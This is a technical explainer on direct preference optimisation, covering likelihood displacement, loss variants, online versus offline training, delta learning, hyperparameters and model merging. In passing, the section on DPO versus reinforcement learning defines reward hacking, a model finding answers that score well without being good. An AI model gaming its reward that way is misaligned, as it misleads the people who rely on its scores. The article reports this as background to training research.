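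A toy model shows how DPO can make the preferred response less likely. Suppose a token's score is a fixed number multiplied by the model's internal state h, and the fixed numbers are −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and 2 for "Yes". At h = −1, the probabilities are 0.73 for "Never", 0.27 for "No" and 0.005 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO raises h, because this makes "No" more likely relative to "Never". At h = 1, "No" is more likely than "Never", but their probabilities have fallen to 0.018 and 0.007, and "Yes" has a probability of 0.98. This happens because the fixed numbers for "No" and "Never" are close together, so raising h changes the gap between their scores much less than it raises the score of "Yes" relative to both.

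Razin's team proved a more general version of this and derived a similarity score for longer answers from the model's internal states. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in groups with higher similarity scores and rose in the least similar groups. The number of words two answers share did not predict the effect.

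In one experiment, researchers used DPO to try to teach two assistants to refuse unsafe requests, but both refused less often afterwards. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The models had written both answers in each pair, and in over 70 per cent of the pairs both answers were refusals. This dataset was unusually bad for the purpose, and DPO on more varied answers labelled by people did not cause the problem. But anyone who generates pairs from a model that already behaves fairly well could create a similar dataset by accident.

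### How much displacement matters

The probability of the chosen answers can fall without the model getting worse. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, looked at individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. Most log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but a typical answer contained at least one token whose log-probability had fallen by about 10. One such token can make an answer of several hundred tokens far less likely, while the model remains just as able to write a similar one.

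Vu and colleagues found that likelihood and quality could move in opposite directions. In one run, DPO made the chosen recordings less likely, yet the word error rate fell from 3.9 to 3.3 per cent. In another, with a different speech model and loss function, the chosen recordings became more likely and the error rate rose from 9.5 to 11.8 per cent.

Displacement is more likely to do harm when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered scores in mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that probability lost by a correct solution will probably go to a wrong one. In open-ended conversation, the lost probability can go to another good answer.

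Some reports use the term loosely. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that a chosen answer's implicit reward rose and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. A positive implicit reward means the chosen answer was still more likely than before training, so this run does not meet Razin's definition.

### Remedies

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement to the KL penalty. If t is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, the penalty adds up t · log t over all answers, weighted by their old probabilities. This function is lowest at t = 0.37, not at t = 1. That doesn't matter when the penalty covers all answers, because the weighted average of t has to be 1. But they proved that the DPO loss also fits a goal in which the penalty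 covers only the answers in the dataset. The best solution to that goal cuts those answers' probabilities to 37 per cent or less of the original if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

The SquaredPO loss replaces t · log t with (log t)² / 2, which is lowest at t = 1. In its developers' tests, it reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO. Im and colleagues keep DPO but add a penalty for changes in the combined, length-adjusted probability of the two answers. They report gains in chat quality and on general benchmarks.

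The older remedy is to add an SFT term that raises the chosen answer's probability. In Razin's refusal experiment, this prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusals more. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked. It therefore makes sense to remove pairs whose answers are nearly equivalent first, then change the loss if the problem remains. TRL records the chosen answers' log-probability during training, and a steep fall is a good reason to read some of the model's answers.

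### The main variants of DPO

Most variants still train directly on preferences but change one part of the loss. The table shows four of these losses for the worked example, with β = 0.1. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Change in log-probability | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive (λ = 2) | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 25 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| Chosen +2, rejected −1 | 0.554 | 4 | 0.554 | 0.925 |
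| Chosen −4, rejected −11 | 0.403 | 4 | 0.744 | 0.848 |

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the margin a target. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so if one answer always wins in the data, training pushes the margin up without limit. The IPO loss is (margin − 1/(2β))², which at β = 0.1 is lowest at a margin of 5, and margins of 3 and 7 have the same loss. The target limits overfitting but not displacement, which Razin's team also found with IPO.

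DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin if the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. The penalty is λ times the fall in the answer's log-probability. With λ = 2, a fall of 4 turns a margin of 7 into −1, and the loss is higher than before training.

Anchored preference optimisation (APO) scores the two answers separately. One variant, APO-zero, raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Its loss in the table is still lowest for the last update, but unlike in DPO, the push to raise the chosen answer's probability does not weaken as the rejected answer's probability falls. Another variant, APO-down, lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one more. Hugging Face recommends APO-down when the model already writes better answers than the chosen ones.

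Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single answers, each labelled good or bad, rather than on pairs. Training moves the log-ratio of good answers above a common reference point and that of bad answers below it. The method suits data such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference tuning in one stage. It trains the model to imitate the chosen answer and adds a term that raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It uses no reference model, which saves memory but removes the explicit restraint on how far the model moves from its starting point.

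SimPO also has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and requires the chosen answer's average to be higher by a set margin. TRL offers a length-normalised loss based on the same idea.

In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) question using one reward for a complete answer. DPO adds up the log-ratios of all tokens and then applies the log-sigmoid function. Their version applies the function at each position and then adds up the results, so a huge gain on one token can't make up for losses on many others. Its weakness is that it compares the two answers position by position, even though the fortieth token of one may have nothing to do with the fortieth token of the other. The theory also allows units longer than single tokens.

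There is no good evidence that any one of these losses is best in general. Vu and colleagues found APO-zero much less sensitive to β than DPO, with word error rates of 3.7 per cent at β = 0.1 and 3.8 per cent at β = 0.01. The difference in sensitivity is large, but it comes from one speech model and two values of β. DPO is a reasonable default, and a variant is worth trying when a run shows the fault that the variant was designed to fix.

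### Why answers get longer

Models often write longer answers after DPO, mainly because of the training data. People and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers even when the quality is the same. If the chosen answers are usually longer, a model can learn to write at length without learning what else made them better.

The sum over tokens also favours long answers. If training raises the log-probability of every token in an answer by 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens gains 1 and an answer of 500 tokens gains 5. A long chosen answer can therefore reduce the loss with a smaller change per token. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* presents SimPO's per-token average as a direct remedy. Averaging removes the advantage of length from the calculation, but any preference for long answers in the data remains.

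Displacement may also contribute to the growth in answer length. In Razin's experiments, the rejected answer was most often the longer one in pairs that lowered the chosen answer's probability, and the chosen answer was often the longer one in pairs that raised it. Training on a mixture of such pairs could make long chosen answers more likely and short ones less likely. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the growth comes from this.

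### The dispute over DPO and reinforcement learning

The case for DPO is mostly practical. Rafailov and colleagues reported that, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, at sentiment control, summarisation and short dialogue. *BiasGRPO* (2026) adds that a fixed dataset makes DPO less prone to unstable training and to reward hacking, in which a model finds answers that score well without being good. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO on about 21,000 pairs to train a research agent because online reinforcement learning was too expensive.

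The case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is that a reward model can score answers that aren't in the preference data. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF and DPO theoretically. If the reward model can represent people's preferences but the language model can't represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If both models are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and DPO trained on newly generated answers can outperform them. RLHF can also need less data. For example, when only 10 of 1,000 features affect the reward, the error of RLHF's reward estimate grows with 10 · log 1,000, or about 70, while DPO's grows with 1,000. These results come from simplified settings, so they explain how a gap could arise but not how large it is in practice.

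Much of this argument confuses the choice of loss with the choice of training answers. Offline DPO trains on pairs of answers fixed in advance. In online DPO, the current model writes new answers at every step, a reward model or a checking program labels them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. Semi-online DPO does the same but updates the copy of the model that writes the answers only every few steps.

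In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Meta, separated the two choices by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all three forms of DPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for conversation, where a reward model scored them. Math500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of another model.

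| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 58.9 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The semi-online runs updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers every 100 steps for mathematics and every 10 for conversation. On Math500, the three methods that used fresh answers scored about five points higher than offline DPO. They were within one point of one another, which is less than the standard error. On the conversation benchmarks, online DPO and GRPO each won once. So fresh answers mattered much more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. The experiment used only one starting model, and larger models or other reward models could give a different result.

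Fresh answers probably help because they show what the model now tends to write. If offline DPO moves probability to a bad answer outside the dataset, nothing in the data corrects it. In online training, the model will soon write that answer, and its low score will make it a rejected answer. This fits another of Lanchantin's findings: in mathematics, the chosen answers' log-probability did not fall substantially in online and semi-online training, and adding an SFT term did not help.

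Online training has its own problems. In the conversation runs, the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so answers grew longer and the team had to choose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward. In the mathematics runs, answers sometimes became very short and accuracy fell, especially when the team kept the reference model fixed. The model trained only on conversation dropped from 47.4 to 35.0 on Math500. Training on both conversation and mathematics prompts avoided this drop and reached 57.3.

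Work from 2026 mostly supports the advantage of newly generated answers. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO, which generates a new set of pairs after each round of training, consistently beat offline DPO. A separately trained preference model was also better than DPO's implicit reward at judging which of two generated answers was preferable. This suggests training a preference model on the fixed data and using it to guide DPO, as a compromise that avoids repeated rounds of generation.

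In a counterexample from Vu and colleagues, the chosen answers were synthetic speech, and halfway through DPO the rejected answers were replaced with new ones from the partly trained model. The word error rate rose by about one percentage point in the second half, and training on the original rejected answers throughout gave a better result. The new rejected answers may not be the cause, because Vu and colleagues also changed the chosen answers and reset the optimiser at the same time. But the chosen answers came from another system, so every improved attempt by the model became a rejected answer, whereas in Lanchantin's online runs the model's own best attempts were the chosen ones.

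Offline DPO is still the obvious place to start for someone with a fixed set of good preference pairs and little computing power. If a reliable reward model or a program that can check answers is available, semi-online DPO is the better choice, because it gets most of the benefit of online training and can generate answers in large parallel batches.

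## Making preference pairs and choosing the settings

The DPO loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so a model can learn only from the differences between them. The pairs can come from people's choices, from two models of unequal strength, or from the model being tuned, with a judge or program grading its answers.

### Where the pairs come from

Asking people to pick the better of two answers is the oldest method and the only one that measures human preferences directly. It also works for qualities that no program can check, such as tact. Hugging Face calls it extremely expensive and hard to scale. If one comparison takes two minutes, 200,000 comparisons take about 6,700 hours. The labels are also noisy because people disagree and get tired, and DPO is sensitive to wrong labels.

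Many developers now use an AI judge instead. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute collected answers from a pool of 22 models to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score each answer. The highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen one, and a lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the scoring cost about $10,000, or just under four cents a prompt.

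Pairing a strong model with a weak one is cheaper still, because it needs no judge. Both models answer each prompt, and the strong model's answer is labeled as chosen. Intel built a popular dataset this way from existing GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answers. The method assumes that the strong model's answer is better, but sometimes the weak model's is. The answers also differ in ways that have little to do with quality, such as length, and the model trained on these pairs learns those differences too.

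The model being tuned can also supply both answers. It writes several for each prompt, and a reward model, an AI judge or a checking program grades them. These pairs reflect what the model tends to write, which helped a great deal in Lanchantin's online runs. But each model needs new answers, and the model being tuned learns the grader's mistakes along with its good judgements. Usable pairs can also be scarce. If a model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time and makes four attempts, all four will be right 66 per cent of the time, leaving no wrong answer to reject. Training on answers that are nearly alike, as the refusals were in Razin's experiment, can do harm.

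### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng's team argue that the chosen answers often do not need to be better than anything the student can write. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning to prefer the better of two answers, even if that answer is no better than its own, and even if SFT on it would do harm. The model learns from the difference in quality within the pair, which they call the delta.

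Their simplest test defined quality as the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before training.

| Training | Bold headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards its examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two answers in each pair, and far past both. The two control runs show that not all DPO training has this effect. The result also shows a risk of DPO, since the tuned model was turning nearly every word into a heading. It had learned from the pairs that more headings were better, but nothing in them indicated how many were enough.

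The best-known example uses GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The student was Tülu 3 8B after SFT, which solved 76.0 per cent of them. The chosen answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, which solved 75.7 per cent, and the rejected ones from Llama 3.2 1B, which solved 44.4 per cent. DPO on these pairs raised the student's score to 81.5 per cent. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) gives two results for SFT on the same material, 70.3 and 46.4 per cent. The first almost certainly comes from SFT on the 3B model's answers and the second from SFT on the 1B model's, which would put them about six and thirty points below the student's starting score.

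Geng and colleagues then tested the idea as a replacement for the whole Tülu 3 preference dataset. They kept the prompts and the student model, and treated the larger model's answer as the better one.

| Pairs used for DPO | Mean of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

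The best of the low-compute datasets matched the original, and generating its answers took about 6 per cent of the computation. However, this result doesn't clearly show that the student can learn from weak answers. Qwen2.5 3B had about the same average as the student but beat it on seven of the eleven benchmarks and scored 63.1 on MATH to the student's 31.2, so those pairs contained plenty of mathematics that the student could not yet do. The smaller Qwen pair is better evidence, because its chosen model was 11.4 points behind the student on average and solved only 66.2 per cent of GSM8K, yet the student's GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 79.8.

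The gain can be small when the model can learn only from the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B version, so no chosen answer was better than what it already wrote. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed instead lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7.

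### Why a weak pair can teach a stronger model

Geng's team proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. Each model is a list of numbers θ, and its accuracy depends only on the cosine between θ and the perfect classifier θ*. Two teachers label the points, and the student trains to prefer the labels of the better teacher, c, to those of the worse one, r. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

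θ_c / ‖θ_c‖ − θ_r / ‖θ_r‖

The component of this update in the direction of θ* equals the first teacher's cosine minus the second's. If the cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, the teachers label about 60 and 53 per cent of points correctly, and the component is 0.2. A student with a cosine of 0.8, which labels about 80 per cent of points correctly, can therefore improve, although imitating either teacher would make it worse.

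The rest of the update comes from the teachers' errors. In high dimensions, these are nearly perpendicular to the student's own errors, so they do little harm at first, but they build up as training goes on. The proof therefore gives an optimal training length, after which the student starts fitting its teachers' mistakes. Language models are far more complicated than this classifier, but their performance during preference tuning often peaks and declines in the same way.

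### How much contrast a pair needs

To measure the effect of the delta's size, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the average gap within pairs grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Better chosen answers also helped, but mainly up to the student's own level. Chosen answers from the 1.5B model, which was well below that level, gave a smaller gain than expected from their gap, and those from models much stronger than the student added little.

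Two datasets made the student worse than it was before preference tuning. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model. During training, the student became less likely to produce either answer in these pairs. Geng's team suspect that pushing down a rejected answer does most harm when that answer is much better than the student's own, which is plausible but untested. The practical lesson is to avoid pairs in which both answers come from models much stronger than the student.

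Treating the larger model's answer as the better one worked about as well as using GPT-4o as a judge. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5 per cent of them. Training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule, and made answers about 200 characters longer. However, size is a poor guide to some qualities. The 3B model was easier than the 1.5B model to prompt into giving unsafe answers, and tuning on that pair made the student more vulnerable too.

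### The Olmo 3 preference data

Ettinger and colleagues used delta learning on a much larger scale for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. They took 200,000 prompts covering conversation, mathematics, code, science and safety. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both with a full chain of reasoning. The team removed chosen answers that named another model or dealt with irrelevant topics. They left the rejected answers unfiltered because they reasoned that a bad rejected answer only adds contrast. Training made a single pass through the data.

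On a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model, they compared DPO on these pairs with more SFT on only the chosen answers. SFT lowered all ten benchmark scores, and their average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO raised the average to 72.9, with the largest gains in mathematics and code, but it lowered the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, from 79.7 to 75.2.

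The harm from SFT is harder to explain here than in the GSM8K example, because the chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model than the student, which averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks. Ettinger's team conjecture that the answers were still weaker than the reasoning data the student had already trained on. That may be right, and the DPO result holds whatever the cause, but they report no test that separates this explanation from others, such as an unsuitable learning rate.

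For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, the team first tried updating the older recipe, which used an AI judge. They switched the judge to GPT-4.1 and replaced the models in the pool with newer ones, but the average score was 55.4, against 55.5 with the old OLMo 2 data. This was probably because every model in the pool was now good, so the two answers in a pair hardly differed. Including some answers from weak models for each prompt raised the average to 56.3, and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised it to 57.4. Pairs of answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, made without a judge, gave 57.6. Combining both kinds of pairs gave 60.4, which suggests that the model learns partly different things from each.

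The large contrast introduced a length bias because the larger Qwen3 model usually wrote more. In a fifth of these pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. The team therefore kept only those conversation pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Mathematics scores fell somewhat, but testers nearly always preferred the shorter answers, and the model did better after the later reinforcement learning. In the weak pairs that Geng's team made, by contrast, the rejected answers were longer on average, probably because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

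The team chose the prompts largely by trial and error. Adding more coding prompts, for example, lowered coding scores. Guided by smaller experiments, the team built nine mixtures by hand and kept the one that tested best.

### Removing test questions

Public prompt collections often contain benchmark questions, and a model trained on them will score higher than it should. Decontamination means searching the training data for these questions and removing them. Ettinger and colleagues split each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and dropped a training example if it contained at least half of a question's runs. A question of 27 tokens has 20 runs, so they dropped any example that contained ten or more of them. They made exceptions for stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which match by chance.

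The prompts are the main part of preference data to check for test questions, because a test question is just as harmful when paired with two new answers. Matching runs of eight words misses reworded questions, since changing every eighth word leaves no run intact, and a translation shares almost no runs with the original. A suspiciously large gain on one public benchmark, with no gain on similar private questions, is a reason to search the data again by meaning.

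### Learning rate

Hugging Face published unusually thorough tests of the settings for SmolLM3, which can answer directly or think at length first. The pairs for thinking mode came from the same two models as Olmo 3's, Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. The first test compared loss functions on pairs about following instructions. APO-zero did best, raising IFEval by 15 to 20 percentage points in both modes. The prompts were written to teach exactly what IFEval measures, so a gain that large should not be expected elsewhere. APO-zero also had the best results on other subjects.

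The team then tried learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, compared with the 2 × 10⁻⁵ they had used for SFT. A rate about a tenth of the SFT rate improved both modes, and anything higher damaged the thinking mode. They used 10⁻⁶ for the final model, which is a twentieth of the SFT rate, and advise others to search between a fifth and a twentieth of the SFT rate.

The Olmo settings show how rough this rule is.

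| Setting | SmolLM3 | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, merged | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Preference learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| β | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Pairs | 169,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |

The learning rate for preference tuning was 1/80 of the SFT rate for Olmo 3 Instruct and less than 1/700 for Olmo 3 Think. Differences in the loss and batch sizes may account for part of the gap. For a model that already reasons at length, the learning-rate search should extend well below 1/20 of the SFT rate.

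### The value of β and what it does

For SmolLM3, Hugging Face tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.99, and 0.1 worked best both with and without long thinking. Lower values made the model perform worse than it had after SFT. Without long thinking, performance was stable over much of the range.

The derivation of DPO implies that a high β holds the model closer to the reference model. Hugging Face's explanation of these results reverses this, describing a low β as keeping the model close and a high β as letting it follow the preference data. The SmolLM3 runs that failed at low β therefore probably moved too far from the reference model. This matches Vu's speech model, which also did far worse at a low β. The error doesn't affect the measurements, but anyone who reads the accompanying advice and lowers β to protect a model's existing skills will put those skills at greater risk.

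The two losses use β differently, so the Olmo value of 5 is not fifty times stricter than 0.1. Ettinger and colleagues divided each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. A β of 5 therefore multiplies the total log-ratio by 0.01 for a 500-token answer and by 0.1 for a 50-token answer. Anyone reusing a β from another recipe also needs its loss formula.

### How many pairs

SmolLM3 did about equally well with anything from 2,000 to 340,000 pairs, except that its thinking mode got worse beyond 100,000. Even the models trained on small sets did better than the SFT model. A few thousand pairs are therefore enough for a first attempt, or for comparing loss functions or learning rates.

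The best number of preference pairs depends on the skill. In the Olmo experiments, scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Scores on AIME 2024 were still rising when the other two had begun to fall, so the team tried several numbers of pairs and picked the best compromise.

With one epoch, the number of pairs also sets the length of training. At the Olmo batch size of 128, 200,000 pairs make about 1,560 updates. The learning rate falls steadily until the end of the planned run, so a long run stopped halfway ends while the rate is still high. A separate short run on half the data is a fairer test of whether less data would be enough.

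### Online DPO after reinforcement learning

Preference tuning is the last stage of training for Mistral's small Ministral 3 models. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, trained the reasoning versions with SFT, then reinforcement learning, and finally online DPO. They used online DPO because models trained to reason were often worse at ordinary conversation. For each pair of new answers, a reward model estimates the probability that the first is better. It sees only the final answers, not the chains of reasoning.

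They used this probability in place of a firm label. If q is the probability that the first answer is better and m is its log-ratio minus the second's, a loss of this kind is

loss = −q · log σ(βm) − (1 − q) · log σ(−βm)

With q = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 8.5, and a larger margin raises it. For a near tie with q = 0.5, the loss is lowest at a margin of zero. Ordinary DPO would treat both preferences as certain and keep widening the margin.

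Online training also let the team deal with endless repetition. Any answer that got stuck in a loop automatically lost its comparison, so training discouraged loops as they appeared. A fixed dataset can do this only if it contains the loops the student is prone to.

This last stage greatly improved the scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions on conversation benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter version did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, but people preferred it in Mistral's internal comparisons, so the company released it. Liu's team also found that the smallest model was more sensitive to its training settings, so a setting that works at 14 billion parameters needs testing again at 3 billion.

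### Signs of a bad run

The ordinary DPO loss should be 0.693 on the first batch. A clearly different value points to a bug, such as using the wrong reference model or handling the two copies of the model differently. Splitting training across GPUs can also cause faults. Geng and Lambert describe a training loss that went wrong at large scale on Olmo 3, which they fixed by changing how the GPUs communicated and divided up the model.

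After that, the training curves are a poor guide to quality. DPO trains the model to widen the margin between chosen and rejected answers, so the margin rises in good runs and bad ones. If it keeps rising while scores on held-out tests fall, the model is still getting better at telling these particular pairs apart but is getting worse at something else. Detecting this requires saving checkpoints and testing them during the run, including on subjects that the pairs don't cover. The usual remedies are fewer pairs, a lower learning rate or a higher β. If both answers in the pairs are becoming much less likely, the pairs themselves may be at fault, as with those from the 72B and 32B models.

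The next thing to check is whether answers are getting longer. It is enough to record the average answer length on the same few hundred ordinary prompts before training and at each checkpoint. If answers become 50% longer and scores from an AI judge rise, much of the gain may come from the judge's bias toward longer answers. Geng and Lambert recall that an Olmo model scored better on tests for made-up facts but seemed to make up more in use, which they traced to length bias in the preference pairs.

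The easiest way to spot broken formatting is to read the tuned model's answers. The model may overuse headings, loop, leave out the marker that ends its turn or fail to close its reasoning. It may also give the wrong name. Olmo models at one stage identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen, which a model can learn from answers written by other models. Asking a checkpoint who made it takes a few seconds, and the obvious fix is to filter such claims out of the chosen answers.

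A run can also appear to train normally but gain little because it started from the wrong checkpoint. Geng and Lambert found that one SFT model scored lower than another before DPO but much higher after both were trained with it. Running a short DPO trial from each of the two or three best SFT checkpoints is a safer way to choose between them than comparing their SFT scores.

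## Using merging and preference tuning together

A developer using both methods has to choose their order. If merging comes first, preference tuning can repair faults that the merge introduced. Merging last can bring back skills that tuning damaged, and the developer can try another merging coefficient without a new training run. Developers can also alternate the two, but this takes much more compute. All three approaches have produced good models, but few studies compare them on the same model.

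### Merging before preference tuning

Olmo 3 Think 32B is a simple example of merging before preference tuning. After trying several learning rates in SFT, Ettinger and colleagues used mergekit to take a weighted average of two checkpoints, one trained at 10⁻⁴ and the other at 5 × 10⁻⁵, then ran DPO on the result. Both checkpoints came from the same recipe, so the merge didn't add a new subject area. It probably helped in the same way as other model soups, by canceling some of the errors that differed between runs. The size of the gain is unclear because their account of SFT doesn't include separate scores for the two checkpoints and the merge. The team had also used merging earlier, in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on 100 billion tokens of selected text. They ran that stage twice with the data in different orders and averaged the two models.

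The main argument for merging before preference tuning is that the tuning then acts on the combined model. If the merge left mixed formats or missing end-of-turn markers, these faults appear in the merged model's own answers, and on-policy training can treat those answers as the rejected ones. Preference pairs generated by a specialist model before the merge are less useful for this, because the merged model writes somewhat differently.

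A merged starting point may also make reinforcement learning steadier. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its 111-billion-parameter model, found that reinforcement learning for a coding specialist was more stable and gave better results when it started from a merged checkpoint rather than an individual one. Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, used a model soup as the reference model instead. This let the tuned model move further from its reference without becoming unstable, and the method consistently beat ordinary PPO on Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

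Merging before preference tuning has two drawbacks. The tuning can damage the merged skills again, especially those that the preference pairs don't cover, and changing the balance between skills means repeating the tuning.

### SmolLM3 and the merge after tuning

Hugging Face merged SmolLM3 as the last step, after preference tuning, to recover its performance on long texts. According to the release announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), preference tuning improved the model in mathematics, code, chat and several other subjects, but the tuned model did worse than before on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and use information in long texts.

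To give the model this skill, Hugging Face had trained it on 100 billion tokens, extending its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A technique called YaRN, which rescales the way a model represents token positions, doubled that to 128,000. The team then trained the model on about 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning, followed by SFT and preference tuning with APO. They traced the loss of this skill to the reasoning stage. The preference data probably contributed too, since the team had limited its examples to 24,000 tokens each.

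Fixing the reasoning data would have meant repeating that stage and everything after it. The team used mergekit instead:

1. They averaged the checkpoints from preference tuning into a soup.
2. They blended the soup with an earlier checkpoint that was still good at long documents, giving the soup a weight of 0.9 and the earlier checkpoint 0.1.

The blend recovered the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and Hugging Face released it as the final model.

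If all the preference-tuned checkpoints had lost the skill, averaging them could not have restored it alone, so the recovery must have come mainly from the older checkpoint. If the averaged checkpoints were trained from that older one, the blend undoes only a tenth of each later change to the weights, and it is surprising that this was enough. The later training may have disrupted the skill without erasing it, but Hugging Face did not test this.

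The ratio of 0.9 to 0.1 worked best in the team's tests. The announcement gives no RULER scores from before the merge or for other ratios, and it doesn't compare the model's other skills before and after the merge. The example is good evidence that a late merge can restore a specific skill, but weak evidence that it can do so without weakening others.

It is also unclear which checkpoint was given the 0.1 weight. The announcement calls it "a mid-training checkpoint", but Hugging Face uses "mid-training" for both the long-context stage and the reasoning stage. The checkpoint from the end of the reasoning stage would be an odd choice, since that stage caused the loss. The download page, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints*, lists an "LC expert" separately from the "Mid training" checkpoint. LC presumably stands for long context, so this expert is the most likely ingredient, though neither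 page confirms this. One could check by blending the published soup with each candidate and seeing which result matches the released weights.

### Averaging and the alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of existing skills during preference training the alignment tax. The loss can be large, as when Lanchantin's team trained a model only on conversation and it lost 12 points on Math500. The usual merging remedy is to blend some of the earlier weights back in. Cohere used it because its specialist models tended to forget how to handle long documents after training on short ones. Merging a specialist with its original base model recovered much of the lost ability and kept the new skill.

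This trade can be favourable because, for small changes to the weights, the KL divergence from the reference model grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, while the reward grows roughly in proportion to the distance. Going halfway back would then keep half of the gain in reward but only a quarter of the divergence. Real tuning makes larger changes, but Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 7B. As they blended a tuned model back towards its starting point, the divergence fell proportionally more than the reward. At a given divergence, the blends earned more reward than the checkpoints saved during training, so blending back gave a better compromise than stopping the training early.

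*Disperse-Then-Merge* (2024) uses merging to address a similar loss in SFT, where knowledge and reasoning scores can fall late in training. It suggests that biases in the training data are one cause. The method splits the data into portions, trains a separate model on each and merges the models, so that a bias in one portion affects only one of them. On a series of standard benchmarks, it beat more elaborate methods of selecting data and regularizing training.

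### Merging repeatedly during tuning

WARP, short for weight averaged rewarded policies, builds merging into reinforcement learning ("policy" here means the model being trained). Each round has three steps:

1. Train two copies of the model separately on the same prompts in different orders.
2. Merge the copies with SLERP.
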